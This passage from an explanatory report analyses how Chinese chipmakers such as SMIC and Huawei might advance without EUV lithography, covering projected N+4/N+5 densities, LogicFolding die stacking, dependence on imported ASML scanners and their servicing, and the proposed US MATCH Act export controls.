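YMTC also makes the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and bonds the two together, a technique it calls Xtacking. Samsung licensed the patents in February 2025. HBM makers are moving towards the same kind of direct bonding as their stacks grow taller. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC and CXMT team up to accelerate Chinese domestic HBM production* relays a DigiTimes report that YMTC and CXMT were exploring a partnership. YMTC is still testing its own DRAM, at about 5,000 wafers a month.

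## How much further can Chinese chips improve without EUV?

Processors are harder to shrink than memory, and SMIC's N+3 process already needs quadruple patterning for its fins and probably for its lowest wires. The two ways to go further without EUV are for SMIC to keep shrinking its standard cells and for Huawei to bond one layer of circuits on top of another. Shrinking could take SMIC to about the density TSMC reached in 2020, and perhaps one step beyond. Stacking fits more transistors per square millimetre of chip but does not yield more transistors per wafer.

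### Two more flat generations, on paper

Ahmad and Wagner made the most detailed public projection, using their measurements of N+3 to work out what SMIC could still change. They describe the next two processes, N+4 and N+5, as theoretical.

| | N+3 (measured) | N+4 (projected) | N+5 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 54 nm | 53 nm |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 198 nm | 170 nm |
| M0 pitch | 32.5 nm | – | about 34 nm |
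| M1 pitch | 38 nm | 36 or 54 nm | – |
| M2 pitch | 40 nm | about 35 nm | looser than N+4 |
| Transistor density (MTr/mm²) | 113.4 | 137.8 | 163.6 |
| Nearest foreign process | TSMC N6 | TSMC N5 | Intel 18A, high-performance cells |

Most of the gain in N+4 comes from shorter cells. SMIC could shorten them by going back from five M0 signal wires to four. Removing one wire at a pitch of 32.5 nanometres would cut the cell height from 228 nanometres to about 196, close to the projected 198. SMIC's patent application on mandrels of two widths describes how to fit four wires with quadruple patterning.

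The transistors underneath also have to fit into the shorter cell. In the N+3 processor cores, two pairs of fins and the two gaps between the pairs take up 230 nanometres (32 + 78 + 32 + 88), which is practically the whole cell height. Most of the 30-nanometre reduction therefore has to come from the gaps. Ahmad and Wagner suggest narrowing the insulation between the two kinds of transistor in each cell from two units of the layout grid to one, as Intel did on its Intel 4 process and TSMC on its 3nm family.

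A shorter cell also leaves less room for the wires above it. An N+3 cell is 5.7 M2 wire pitches tall, and keeping that ratio in a 198-nanometre cell requires an M2 pitch of about 35 nanometres. Double patterning on an immersion scanner can't go below about 38 nanometres, so M2 would need quadruple patterning. If SMIC keeps three M1 wires for every two gates, the M1 pitch falls to 36 nanometres and that layer would also need quadruple patterning. With one M1 wire per gate, the pitch would be 54 nanometres, but designers would have fewer ways to connect the transistors.

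N+5 would move the power wires to the back of the wafer, as Intel's 18A does, and would also move the contacts that feed the transistors there. The wires on the front could then be slightly further apart, even as the cells shrink to 170 nanometres.

The gate pitch can't shrink much further. Ahmad and Wagner put the practical limit at 48 nanometres even for fabs with EUV. If SMIC reached 48 nanometres with N+5 cells, the density would still be only about 181 MTr/mm², roughly that of Intel's densest 18A cells.

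They give no dates for these processes, but they expect N+4 to take longer than N+3, which reached the market more than two years after N+2. That would put N+4 in 2028 at the earliest. TSMC was selling chips of that density in 2020.

### Why the difficulties add up

Other companies have already taken most of the individual steps in N+4. Intel, for example, reached a gate pitch of about 54 nanometres without EUV on its 10nm process. Ahmad and Wagner still expect combining the steps to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3, because the difficulty is cumulative. If five changes each ruin 5% of the dies, together they ruin 23%.

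The changes also use up the same margins for error. Designers have fewer ways to work around a weak spot in a cell with fewer wires, and tighter spacing between transistors leaves less room for the contacts.

The loss of precision is a bigger problem than the extra scanner time. By the step counts given earlier for one fine wiring layer, moving M1 and M2 from double to quadruple patterning adds two exposures, two spacer depositions and eight etching or stripping steps per wafer. Two exposures add little to the sixty or more that such a process already needs. But a cut one pitch wide leaves a margin of a quarter of the pitch on each side, so the margin on M2 would shrink from 10 nanometres to less than 9.

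A small rise in defects could cancel the benefit of N+4 for large chips. N+4 would fit 21.5% more transistors on a 600-square-millimetre AI processor die, but if the yield of that die fell from 40% to 33%, each wafer would hold no more working transistors than before. Under the simple yield model, about a fifth more defects would cause that drop.

N+5 replaces some of these problems with new ones. The fab would have to thin the wafer, uncover the contacts from behind, line up new patterns with the transistors on the front and add metal to the back. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+5 would match the density of Intel's high-performance cells but be much more expensive, and would not compete with the leading processes on cost.

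### Have Chinese fabs reached the limit of DUV?

David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese chipmakers may have reached their limit. "They are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have, he says in the Hindustan Times. Fred Chen, who writes as chentfred, is much more optimistic. One of his articles is titled *Kirin 9030 Hints at SMIC's Possible Paths Toward >300 MTr/mm2 Without EUV*, where MTr/mm2 means million transistors per square millimetre.

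The 156-nanometre cell that chentfred derives from SMIC's patent application could come from such a path, and its height is within the range of TSMC's 3nm and 2nm cells. It has a density of 175 MTr/mm² under the Bohr metric with a gate pitch of 54 nanometres. It would need a gate pitch of about 31 nanometres to exceed 300 MTr/mm², far below the 48 nanometres that is practical with EUV. A density above 300 therefore requires much shorter cells, a second layer of transistors or a density formula that gives higher figures.

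Dai's claim is hard to test because he does not say what has stopped shrinking. The pitch of parallel lines has not reached its minimum of about 19 nanometres. The memory maker CXMT already reports a pitch of 23.9 nanometres, although quadruple patterning works better for memory than for logic.

The two views conflict less if Dai means the finest pitch on a logic chip. N+4 would not need a finer pitch than the 32.5 nanometres SMIC already makes, because it would gain density by extending quadruple patterning to more layers and removing a wire. N+5 would loosen the finest pitch to 34 nanometres. SMIC could therefore raise its density by up to 44% over two generations without shrinking its finest lines further.

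If Dai means density, no product contradicts him yet. Huawei's newest processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, appears to use N+3 again for its finer die, but this is weak evidence of a limit because the chip came only a year after the first N+3 chip. SMIC may also not be aiming for the finest lines it can print. chentfred suggests that the preference for flexible layouts in SMIC's patent application fits Huawei's turn towards stacking.

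### Gate-all-around transistors made with DUV

Another possible step is to replace the fin transistor, whose gate covers the channel on three sides, with a gate-all-around transistor. Its channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate wraps completely around each one. The gate can then shut off the current more reliably, which matters more as the channel gets shorter.

In 2026 the Institute of Microelectronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced that it had built working gate-all-around transistors with immersion DUV scanners. Ye Tianchun, chief engineer of the state programme for chipmaking technology, presented the result at the IC World conference in Beijing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China crafts working 3nm gate-all-around transistors without EUV*. The institute has worked on the technology since 2020 and described this stage as early process integration.

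Ye reported the devices' on/off ratio, which is the current that flows when a transistor is on divided by the current that leaks when it is off. The two values were 970,000 and 760,000, against a threshold of 500,000, so the gates control the stacked sheets well. But the ratio does not depend on how closely the transistors are packed, and the institute has not disclosed their gate pitch, wire pitch, sheet dimensions or density. Tom's Hardware concludes that the work validates a way of building the transistor but is far from a 3nm manufacturing process. No company has made gate-all-around chips in volume without EUV.

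EUV makes gate-all-around transistors easier to build. *Scaling opportunities for gate all around and beyond*, a review by IBM researchers, found that EUV most simplifies the steps that form the transistor itself. A fab without EUV has to use multi-patterning for those steps. It also needs the sideways-etching machines that the American rules restrict.

Even a perfect transistor would not shrink the contacts or the lowest wires. The gate pitch has to fit the gate, an insulating spacer on either side and the metal contact to the next transistor. A pitch of 54 nanometres might consist of a 16-nanometre gate, two 7-nanometre spacers and a 24-nanometre contact. Better control might let the fab shorten the gate to 13 nanometres, which would raise the density by only 6%. Narrowing the contact would save more, but a narrow contact is harder to etch and fill and has a higher resistance.

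According to TecnoAndroid, the analyst known as aog T considers the contact trenches and the M0 wires among SMIC's most stubborn problems, and thinks a better transistor would not directly help with either. He does think it could help indirectly, because transistors with better gate control can be spaced further apart and still perform as well as denser fins. This could help SMIC fit four M0 wires into a cell instead of five.

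That leads to the same 198-nanometre cell as the N+4 projection. The density is 137.8 MTr/mm² with a gate pitch of 54 nanometres, and about 131 with today's pitch of 57. On this account, gate-all-around transistors would make N+4 easier to build or faster, but its density would still be that of a 5nm process.

### Tau scaling and LogicFolding

Huawei's alternative is to stop measuring progress by size. On 25 May 2026 its semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, presented what she calls the tau scaling law at the International Symposium on Circuits and Systems (ISCAS). Tau (τ) is the time a signal or a piece of data takes to get where it is going. In the accompanying paper, *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026), she proposes to reduce that time at every level, from the single transistor to the data centre:

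new τ = old τ ÷ α

She puts α at about 1.3 a year for phones and up to 10 a year for AI systems. The formula sets a target but does not explain how to reach it. Ahmad and Wagner point out that other companies call the same approach system-technology co-optimisation. TechInsights' *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* says more bluntly that "there's little new here".

LogicFolding is Huawei's method of splitting logic between stacked dies. A wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length, so the delay of a bare wire grows with the square of its length. Designers reduce this delay by inserting repeaters, small amplifiers that take up space and power. LogicFolding instead shortens the wires by moving some of the circuit onto a second layer.

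Splitting a square block of logic evenly over two layers halves its footprint. A block with sides of 1 millimetre shrinks to sides of 0.71 millimetres, so a typical wire should get about 29% shorter. He Tingbo reports that the wires in a representative core became about 30% shorter, and that the core needed less than half as many repeaters for the clock signal that keeps the circuits in step.

The manufacturer makes the connections by hybrid bonding, which involves finishing two wafers, polishing their surfaces flat and pressing them together face to face so that their tiny copper pads fuse. The pads have to be nearly as close together as the top wires of each die, or signals must detour sideways to reach a pad. Huawei's top wires have a pitch of 720 nanometres and its pads a pitch of 1.5 micrometres, a ratio of about 2. He Tingbo gives 3 as the practical maximum ratio and 1 as the ideal.

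The first chip of this kind, which the paper calls Kirin 2026, went on sale in September as the Kirin 9050 Pro. It has around 50 million vertical connections, of which 10% to 15% carry signals, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026). The others mostly deliver power. Huawei reports that the fastest core runs at 3.1 gigahertz, up from 2.75, and plans to reach 4 gigahertz by 2029. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* notes that the previous three generations gained only 0.15 gigahertz in total.

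Chipmakers have sold stacked chips for years. In 2021, AMD began selling processors with a layer of cache memory bonded to them, and TSMC has mass-produced bonded dies since 2022. Intel's stacked Lakefield chip left the market after appearing in two consumer products, according to Caixin's *Huawei's Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026). Huawei says its design is new because it divides one block of logic between layers, which is harder than moving a whole block, such as cache, to a second die.

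It is unclear how much of this the Kirin 9050 Pro does. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes a teardown that found mostly cache and input-output circuits on the lower die. That makes the chip look more like AMD's design than the name LogicFolding suggests. The teardown does not contradict Huawei outright, because He Tingbo calls this version "deliberately conservative" and writes that her engineers folded only selected critical paths. Her paper is a preprint, and its official record lists peer review as pending.

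Experts outside Huawei tend to think the method is workable. Andrew Kahng, a chip scientist at the University of California, San Diego, called the plan viable in PhoneArena's *U.S. chip scientist says Huawei's plan to make advanced node chips*. The article also reports that Huawei has made 381 chips this way, but He Tingbo gives that number for all the chips her division brought to volume production between 2020 and 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called LogicFolding a breakthrough for Huawei but no threat to TSMC.

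### Heat

Two active layers produce heat under the same surface, and the heat from one has to pass through the other. Huawei responded to this concern in September with measurements from the new Kirin. At equal performance, power fell by 66% in the unit that runs AI models, 58% in the graphics processor and 41% in the fastest core.

TrendForce's account of the AI unit has enough detail to separate the causes. Power in a switching circuit follows:

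power = capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

The unit still performs 29 trillion operations a second, but at a 63% lower clock speed, so it must do about 2.7 times as much work in each cycle. The extra circuits this requires cancel the power saving from the slower clock. The voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.55 volts, which by itself cuts power to (0.55 ÷ 0.85)², or 42% of its old level, but Huawei measured 34%. The remaining reduction, about a fifth, is close to the 20% by which TrendForce says typical wires were shortened.

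Most of the saving therefore comes from using many more transistors at a lower speed and voltage, which any designer with transistors to spare can do. Stacking provides the room for them. But power per square millimetre fell by 73%, more than power itself, so the unit must cover about 26% more area than before. If it fills both layers, it uses about two and a half times as much silicon for the same work.

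The results apply at equal performance and do not show how hot the chip gets when every unit runs at full speed. He Tingbo acknowledges that tau is "a time law, not a joule law". If designers use all the time they save to raise clock speeds, power goes up. Ahmad and Wagner note that nobody outside Huawei knows how much power its faster test cores draw. The roadmap aims for roughly 5 gigahertz by 2031.

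### Alignment, yield and design tools

Bonding tolerates much larger alignment errors than lithography does. Huawei needs the two wafers to line up within 500 nanometres, a tolerance about 200 times looser than the 2.4-nanometre overlay limit in the American scanner rule. LogicFolding therefore moves part of the difficulty away from the machines that the controls restrict most tightly.

It is still demanding, because the error has to stay small across a whole wafer. If one wafer stretches by one part in a million more than the other, pads at the edge, 150 millimetres from the centre, are 150 nanometres out of place. A temperature difference of less than half a degree is enough to cause that in silicon, and wafers also bow as layers of metal build up on them. The tolerance will tighten as the pads move closer together. Huawei has test chips with a pad pitch of 1 micrometre and plans to reach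 720 nanometres within three years. According to TrendForce, warpage and alignment are among the problems that need another three to five years of work.

The yield of a stack is the yield of each die multiplied together, and then by the yield of the bonding:

stack yield = yield of top die × yield of bottom die × yield of bonding

By this formula, splitting a given amount of circuitry between two stacked dies lowers the yield little, because each half-sized die has a better yield than the original. Adding silicon lowers it much more. If a manufacturer bonds a second die of the same size to a 600-square-millimetre AI die with a yield of 40%, the stack has a yield of 16%, even if the bonding never fails. Two wafers that would have given 72 working unstacked dies then give about 14 working stacks, which contain 29 dies.

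A manufacturer can avoid most of this by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones. That requires equipment that places single dies on a wafer, because bonding whole wafers joins good dies to bad ones. B.W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, told TechSoda that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control such equipment, and that Huawei therefore bonds whole wafers, using machines that are easier to get.

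In a passage on the bonding process, He Tingbo lists the yield as "~100% with smart redundancy". Spare connections make a figure like that plausible for the bonding alone. If a chip has 100,000 vias through the silicon and they fail at her upper limit of 100 per million, ten would fail on each chip on average. If the repair circuits fix 99.9% of these faults, only about one chip in a hundred keeps a bad via. But this redundancy does not repair defects in the transistors.

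She also said the whole chip yields slightly better than its predecessor, according to Caixin's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026). That is possible for a phone chip after a year of experience with N+3, but she gave no figure.

The two wafers may also differ, since they can come from separate batches or even separate processes. A signal that crosses from a fast wafer to a slow one may then arrive at the wrong time. Existing design software assumes a single flat die and does not handle this well. He Tingbo calls new software the most important investment of the next decade, and researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype for LogicFolding.

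### When the Ascend processors will use it

AI processors have the most to gain from stacking in the long run. Today memory sits beside the processor, and all data crosses the edge of the die. Doubling the length of each side quadruples the area for computing but only doubles the edge for connections. He Tingbo argues that better transistors cannot fix this mismatch, but that memory, power and optical links mounted above or below the die would grow with its area.

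Sources disagree about when Huawei's Ascend chips will start using LogicFolding. TecnoAndroid reports that the Ascend 960 will use it and that Huawei has moved that chip forward from the third quarter of 2027 to the first. According to He Tingbo's paper, LogicFolding will first appear in the Ascend 990, around 2030. Until then, the Ascend line is to rely on several dies side by side and on coarser forms of stacking.

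The later date is more credible because it comes from the head of the division that designs the chips, while TecnoAndroid cites no source for its claim. Yield also supports the later date, since bonding whole wafers reduces yield far more for a large AI die than for a phone chip. Huawei may have changed its plans since May, but it could also have brought the 960 forward without folding its logic.

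### Is 14A-equivalent density by 2031 realistic?

He Tingbo told ISCAS that Huawei's best chips would match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. TSMC plans to introduce its version of this generation, also called 14A, in 2028.

Her densities use a simpler formula than the Bohr metric:

density = 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

The Bohr metric uses 1.474 instead of the 2, so Huawei's figures are 35.7% higher for the same cells. Wu Zihao of Ronghe Semiconductor Consulting made this point to Caixin and calculated that the 238 MTr/mm² Huawei claims for the Kirin 9050 Pro is 175 by the Bohr metric. The formula gives 154 for N+3, close to Huawei's 155 for the previous chip.

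Huawei then adds the layers together and divides by the area of one. The increase from 155 to 238 is about 55%, so the second layer contributes roughly half as much as a full layer of N+3 logic would. If the lower die is mostly cache and input-output circuits, even that share overstates its logic, because both formulas describe logic cells. 24 Chasa's launch report, *„Хуауей“ представи серията смартфони Mate 90 с нови чипове Kirin*, gives the same 238 but as a 28% increase over the previous chip, which would put that chip at 186 instead of 155.

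He Tingbo's paper sets a target of more than 400 MTr/mm² for 2031, although another passage gives 2026 to 2035 as the period for reaching it. Multiplying 400 by 1.474 ÷ 2 gives 295, the figure Ahmad and Wagner use for Huawei's 2031 target. The table compares Huawei's targets with various stacks, using the Bohr metric per square millimetre of the chip's footprint. The densities of the hypothetical stacks are simple multiples of one layer's density.

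| Chip or stack | Density per footprint (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|
| One layer of N+3 | 113 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro, as recalculated by Wu | 175 |
| Huawei's target for 2030 | 215 |
| Two full layers of N+3 | 227 |
| Two full layers of N+4 | 276 |
| Huawei's target for 2031 | 295 |
| Two full layers of N+5 | 327 |
| Three full layers of N+3 | 340 |
| AMD's MI450X (2026) | 460 |

Huawei could meet its 2030 target with two well-filled layers of its current process, but two layers of N+4 would fall short of the 2031 target. Ahmad and Wagner infer that Huawei is counting on a third layer, some use of EUV or aggressive flat scaling. Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, has said that Chinese teams are developing EUV machines, according to *В Китае разрабатываются свои машины для EUV-литографии*.

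The target is therefore feasible on Huawei's terms, though uncertain. But the claim that it equals a 14A process compares a stack with a single layer, and chipmakers that reach 14A will be able to stack it too. AMD's MI450X, an AI processor with a 2nm die on top of a 3nm one, has a theoretical density of 460 by the same count, so it would be 56% denser in 2026 than Huawei's chip in 2031. Both figures are generous because they assume that every layer has the density of pure logic.

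Higher density also does not improve the transistors themselves, so a stack of 7nm-class layers still needs more voltage for a given speed than a newer process does. In Chinese state media, Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) reports that Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications praised the chip but acknowledged that it still trails Apple's 2nm chips in single-core performance.

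Footprint matters most in a phone, where space is short and one chip is enough. For AI processors, wafers from SMIC's most advanced lines are scarcer than space, and stacking uses more of them for each chip. Two layers of N+3 hold twice as many transistors as one because they use twice as much silicon, all of which needs the same multi-patterning. N+4 would put about a fifth more transistors on each wafer if SMIC could keep its yield up. LogicFolding doesn't increase the number of transistors per wafer, so its contribution to China's total computing power depends on how much faster and cooler each transistor can run.

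## How much does the workaround depend on imported machines?

Chinese chipmakers print their wafers on imported immersion scanners, mostly from ASML, whether they shrink their cells or stack their dies. They already own enough of these scanners to expand 7nm-class production several times over. But they have not shown that they can keep the scanners accurate without the manufacturer's help, or replace them with Chinese ones when they wear out.

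### How many scanners China has, and when it bought them

The Hindustan Times cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese fabs, more than double the number at the end of 2023. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports more than 300 in operation. Both figures may include dry scanners as well as immersion ones. A third published figure, 1,400, covers ASML lithography machines of all kinds, so it is a poor guide to how many advanced chips China can make.

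Prices suggest that the two smaller figures count mainly immersion scanners. IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. If the fleet grew by about 170 machines over roughly the same period, the average price was about $76 million. An immersion scanner cost $50 million to $60 million in 2014, according to eeNews Europe, and dry scanners cost much less. The comparison is rough because the spending and fleet estimates cover slightly different periods.

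More than half of the fleet therefore arrived after the end of 2023, when the Dutch already required licences for the best immersion scanners. The Hindustan Times reports that Chinese buyers accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. Their share of immersion scanner sales alone was about 70% in 2024, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025), which summarises a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS found that the rules restricted the less advanced immersion scanners only for specific companies, so most Chinese buyers could still get them. China's share of ASML's revenue then fell to 19% in the first nine months of 2026.

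IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. If that is right, a ban on new sales would do little to slow either company before about the end of 2029.

### How many scanners the advanced lines need

The earlier estimate of scanner time gives a rough idea of how much of this fleet SMIC needs. A scanner that loses no time to rework or slow running makes about 206,000 exposures a month. If a real scanner makes half that many, and each wafer needs 100 immersion exposures (the earlier figure for a 5nm-class process without EUV), one scanner can process about 1,000 wafers a month.

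At about one scanner for every 1,000 wafers a month, the 20,000 that Nikkei's sources reported would need about 20 scanners, and the 45,000 that Patel and colleagues estimated would need about 45. China's reported goal of 100,000 would need about 100, less than a third of the 340 machines. But the further 500,000 that Beijing reportedly wants by 2030 would need another 500 scanners, which exceeds the entire fleet.

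China could therefore reach its nearer goal without buying another scanner, but only by diverting machines that now print DRAM, flash memory and older logic, including about two-thirds of the world's 28nm chips. Some of China's scanners may also be too inaccurate for the most critical layers of a 7nm-class chip, although a fab can use them for the other layers. The number of scanners will limit Chinese output mainly if the government pursues the 2030 goal or if its existing machines deteriorate.

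### What servicing does

A scanner moves each wafer under the lens at high speed while sensors track its position to within a fraction of a nanometre. The surface that holds the wafer wears with use, the lens ages and the sensors drift, so engineers regularly measure the resulting errors and store corrections in the scanner's software. If nobody updates the corrections, overlay (the alignment between layers) gets worse. Other parts, such as those in the laser that produces the light, eventually fail, and the scanner cannot run until someone replaces them.

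Worse overlay uses up the margin for error in multi-patterning. In the earlier example, a cut in a layer with a pitch of 32 nanometres had a margin of 8 nanometres on each side. Independent errors combine roughly as follows:

total error = √(overlay error² + other errors²)

If the other errors come to 6 nanometres, an overlay error of 2 nanometres gives a total of 6.3. An overlay error of 4 nanometres brings the total to 7.2, still within the margin, but one of 6 brings it to 8.5, and some cuts damage the neighbouring lines. Overlay drift may therefore do little harm at first but can ruin many dies as it grows.

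The methods described earlier can keep overlay error low, but they all use scanner time. If a scanner's uptime falls from 97% to 80% and the fab has to redo one in five exposures, its output falls to (0.80 ÷ 0.97) ÷ 1.2, or 69% of what it was, before any yield loss.

Software updates can improve the corrections a scanner makes. Without new updates, the scanner may stay as accurate as it was but not get better, which is a disadvantage for a fab trying to print finer layers on the same machine.

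### How soon output would fall without it

ASML's scanners typically need maintenance by the company about every six months, according to the CNAS report. CNAS's sources expected China's immersion fleet to deteriorate sharply within a year if ASML stopped routine maintenance. IO+ reports that yields at Chinese fabs would degrade within 12 to 18 months. Neither forecast includes an estimate of how far output would fall.

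Restrictions on servicing matter mainly because servicing depends on knowledge as well as parts. TrendForce argues that outside providers may struggle to replace the manufacturer's proprietary software and process parameters. An engineer with a spare sensor still has to calibrate it, and ASML owns the tools for that.

There are also reasons to expect a slower decline. If advanced logic needs only 20 to 45 of the 340 scanners, Chinese fabs could strip less important machines for parts and send their best engineers to the lines that matter most. Production of older chips would then suffer first. Graphien told the Hindustan Times that after a servicing ban the scanners would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make its own scanners. The company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and collect their data.

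Chinese fabs have already lost some foreign support. Since October 2022, "U.S. persons" have needed a licence to service equipment at fabs that make advanced chips in China, yet SMIC brought N+3 to market three years later. This suggests that a Chinese fab can still develop a new process after losing outside engineers. It is limited evidence about scanners, though, because the rule did not apply to ASML's Dutch and Chinese engineers, and American officials may have licensed some of the work.

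### Upgrades by outside firms

Outside firms have reportedly upgraded some of the older ASML scanners in China. These upgrades can't improve resolution much, but a better wafer stage, better sensors or new software could improve overlay and speed.

Suppose ASML ships a scanner with an overlay of 2.5 nanometres, just outside the American control limit of 2.4. If an outside firm then reduces the error by a tenth, the fab has a machine with an overlay of 2.25 that it could not have bought without a licence. Graphien warned in 2023 that a later owner could similarly remove a software restriction on overlay. It is not publicly known how well the upgraded scanners perform, or for how long, so they are better evidence of a weakness in the rule than of extra output.

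### Chinese immersion scanners

China would depend less on imported machines if its own immersion scanners worked well enough in a fab. The most specific report is a Financial Times story, relayed by TrendForce, that SMIC was testing a 28nm DUV machine from the Chinese start-up Yuliangsheng and using it with multi-patterning to make 7nm-class chips. The newspaper's sources thought SMIC could in theory push the machine towards 5nm, with much lower yields.

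A lithography machine labelled "28nm" may still be usable for 7nm-class chips. 28nm is about the finest process a fab can make with single immersion exposures, so the machine should have the resolution needed for multi-patterning. Whether it can make 7nm-class chips in quantity depends on its overlay, speed and reliability, which a fab can test in a trial.

*Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (DIGITIMES, 31 July 2026) covered reports that an immersion scanner developed in China had entered mass production. Kwang and Lee are similarly cautious in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, writing that China "is said to have begun" making such machines in volume. "Mass production" here refers to building the scanners, not to using them in a fab to make chips in volume.

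Samirul Ariff Othman, an economist whom Kwang and Lee interviewed, thinks the question is now whether China can make the machines reliably, keep improving them and achieve competitive yields. Speed matters too. If a Chinese scanner exposed 150 wafers an hour and were available 75% of the time, it would average about 113 an hour. ASML's machine averages 286 on the earlier figures, so a fab would need about two and a half Chinese scanners to replace one of ASML's. A government that cannot buy the foreign machine may accept that, but Chinese suppliers would have to produce many more lenses, lasers and stages.

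A scanner assembled in Shanghai could still depend on imported parts that foreign governments can withhold. In April 2026, members of the US Congress proposed that officials review whether China can yet match foreign DUV light sources, optics, lasers and electrostatic chucks (which hold the wafer flat by electric charge).

### Etching and deposition tools

China has made more visible progress in other chipmaking equipment. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The estimate covers all chipmaking tools, so Chinese companies' share of scanners, or of the tools on an advanced line, could be lower.

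Chinese toolmakers' share of the Chinese market rose, but the market grew so quickly that imports rose too. CNAS found that SMIC and other Chinese companies spent $38 billion in 2024 on equipment from the five leading suppliers in the United States and allied countries, up 66% from about $23 billion in 2022.

Progress in etching and deposition helps the workaround because quadruple patterning requires more etching and deposition steps than exposures. SiCarrier is developing tools for both and is one of the suppliers helping Huali prepare its 7nm line. Volume production at Huali would be better evidence of how well these tools work than their specifications, provided it is clear which steps they perform.

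Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told Kwang and Lee that China's chip industry had "gone wide faster than it has gone deep". The available evidence on tools fits that description. Chinese companies now sell many kinds of machines, but there is little public evidence that these match the best foreign ones on advanced chips.

### The reported EUV prototype

China has also reportedly built a prototype EUV scanner by reverse-engineering older ASML machines, according to TrendForce. An EUV scanner is much harder to build than an immersion scanner. Air and glass absorb its 13.5-nanometre light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and reflect off extremely smooth mirrors instead of passing through lenses. The light source also has to be powerful enough to expose wafers at a useful speed.

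A prototype EUV machine may show that some of its parts work even if it cannot make chips. Even TSMC, which could buy ASML's machines, did not use EUV for its 7nm chips until 2019. China may move faster because it knows the method works and can study existing machines. It would still need masks, photoresists and inspection tools for EUV, and American rules already restrict the machines that check EUV masks.

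If a Chinese EUV scanner reached production, SMIC could use it to replace several immersion exposures on each critical layer, which would remove much of the cost and delay described earlier. Despite the prototype, that is not likely in the next few years, so for now Chinese fabs depend on immersion scanners and on whoever maintains them.

### What the MATCH Act would restrict

A bill before the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would restrict new scanners and the servicing of old ones. Members introduced it in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The committee vote was 36 to 8.

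Comparing two versions of the MATCH Act shows what its sponsors wanted and what they softened. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is the bill that Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced with colleagues from both parties. The House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) is the text prepared for the House committee.

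| | Senate bill as introduced | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | all, by name | by control-list entry |
| Chinese chipmakers covered | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, with their affiliates and partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and any Chinese fab making advanced chips |
| Chinese toolmakers | covered | covered |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
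| Servicing at covered fabs | licence, with a policy of denial | licence |
| Expiry | none | after five years |

The House text covers scanners by referring to an existing control-list entry, but it leaves out one of the entry's parameters. That parameter is probably the overlay condition. If so, the text would cover immersion scanners regardless of how accurately they align layers. This would remove the overlay threshold that Graphien criticised and make upgrading older machines less useful as a way around the rules.

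Both versions define "servicing" to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and maintenance advice. Both exempt existing plants in China owned by companies based elsewhere.

The Senate bill also sets a demanding test for whether China can replace a foreign tool. Chinese suppliers would have to be able to meet 75% of the demand from China and the other restricted countries. Advanced chipmakers elsewhere would also have to be willing to use the Chinese tool instead of the market leader's, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision. None of the reports about Chinese immersion scanners comes close to showing that they meet this test. The bill would cover immersion scanners regardless of the test, but the test could matter for etching and deposition tools.

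The two versions of the bill treat allies in much the same way. American officials would first ask the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers to adopt equivalent controls. If a country had not done so by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to its exports. Those rules could cover any foreign machine with American content or with chips designed or made using American technology. Practically every modern scanner contains such chips. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* points out that the bill also targets Japan's scanner makers, Nikon and Canon.

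The existing rules apply to individual buildings. TrendForce explains that a Chinese company could buy equipment through a fab that made older chips and then change how it used the machines within the group. The bill would make this harder by covering the owner and its affiliates. It also covers Chinese toolmakers, so it would restrict the foreign parts they need to build replacements.

### How much difference the servicing clause would make

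ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* identifies the servicing restriction as the critical part of the bill. The fleet figures support that view, since a ban on new scanners alone would leave China with several times the number its advanced lines now need.

The House version does not direct officials to refuse servicing licences. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the sponsors had dropped a blanket presumption of denial. Bloomberg's Eastland reported on 4 December that the version heading into the annual defence bill had also been softened, so that ASML and other toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban.

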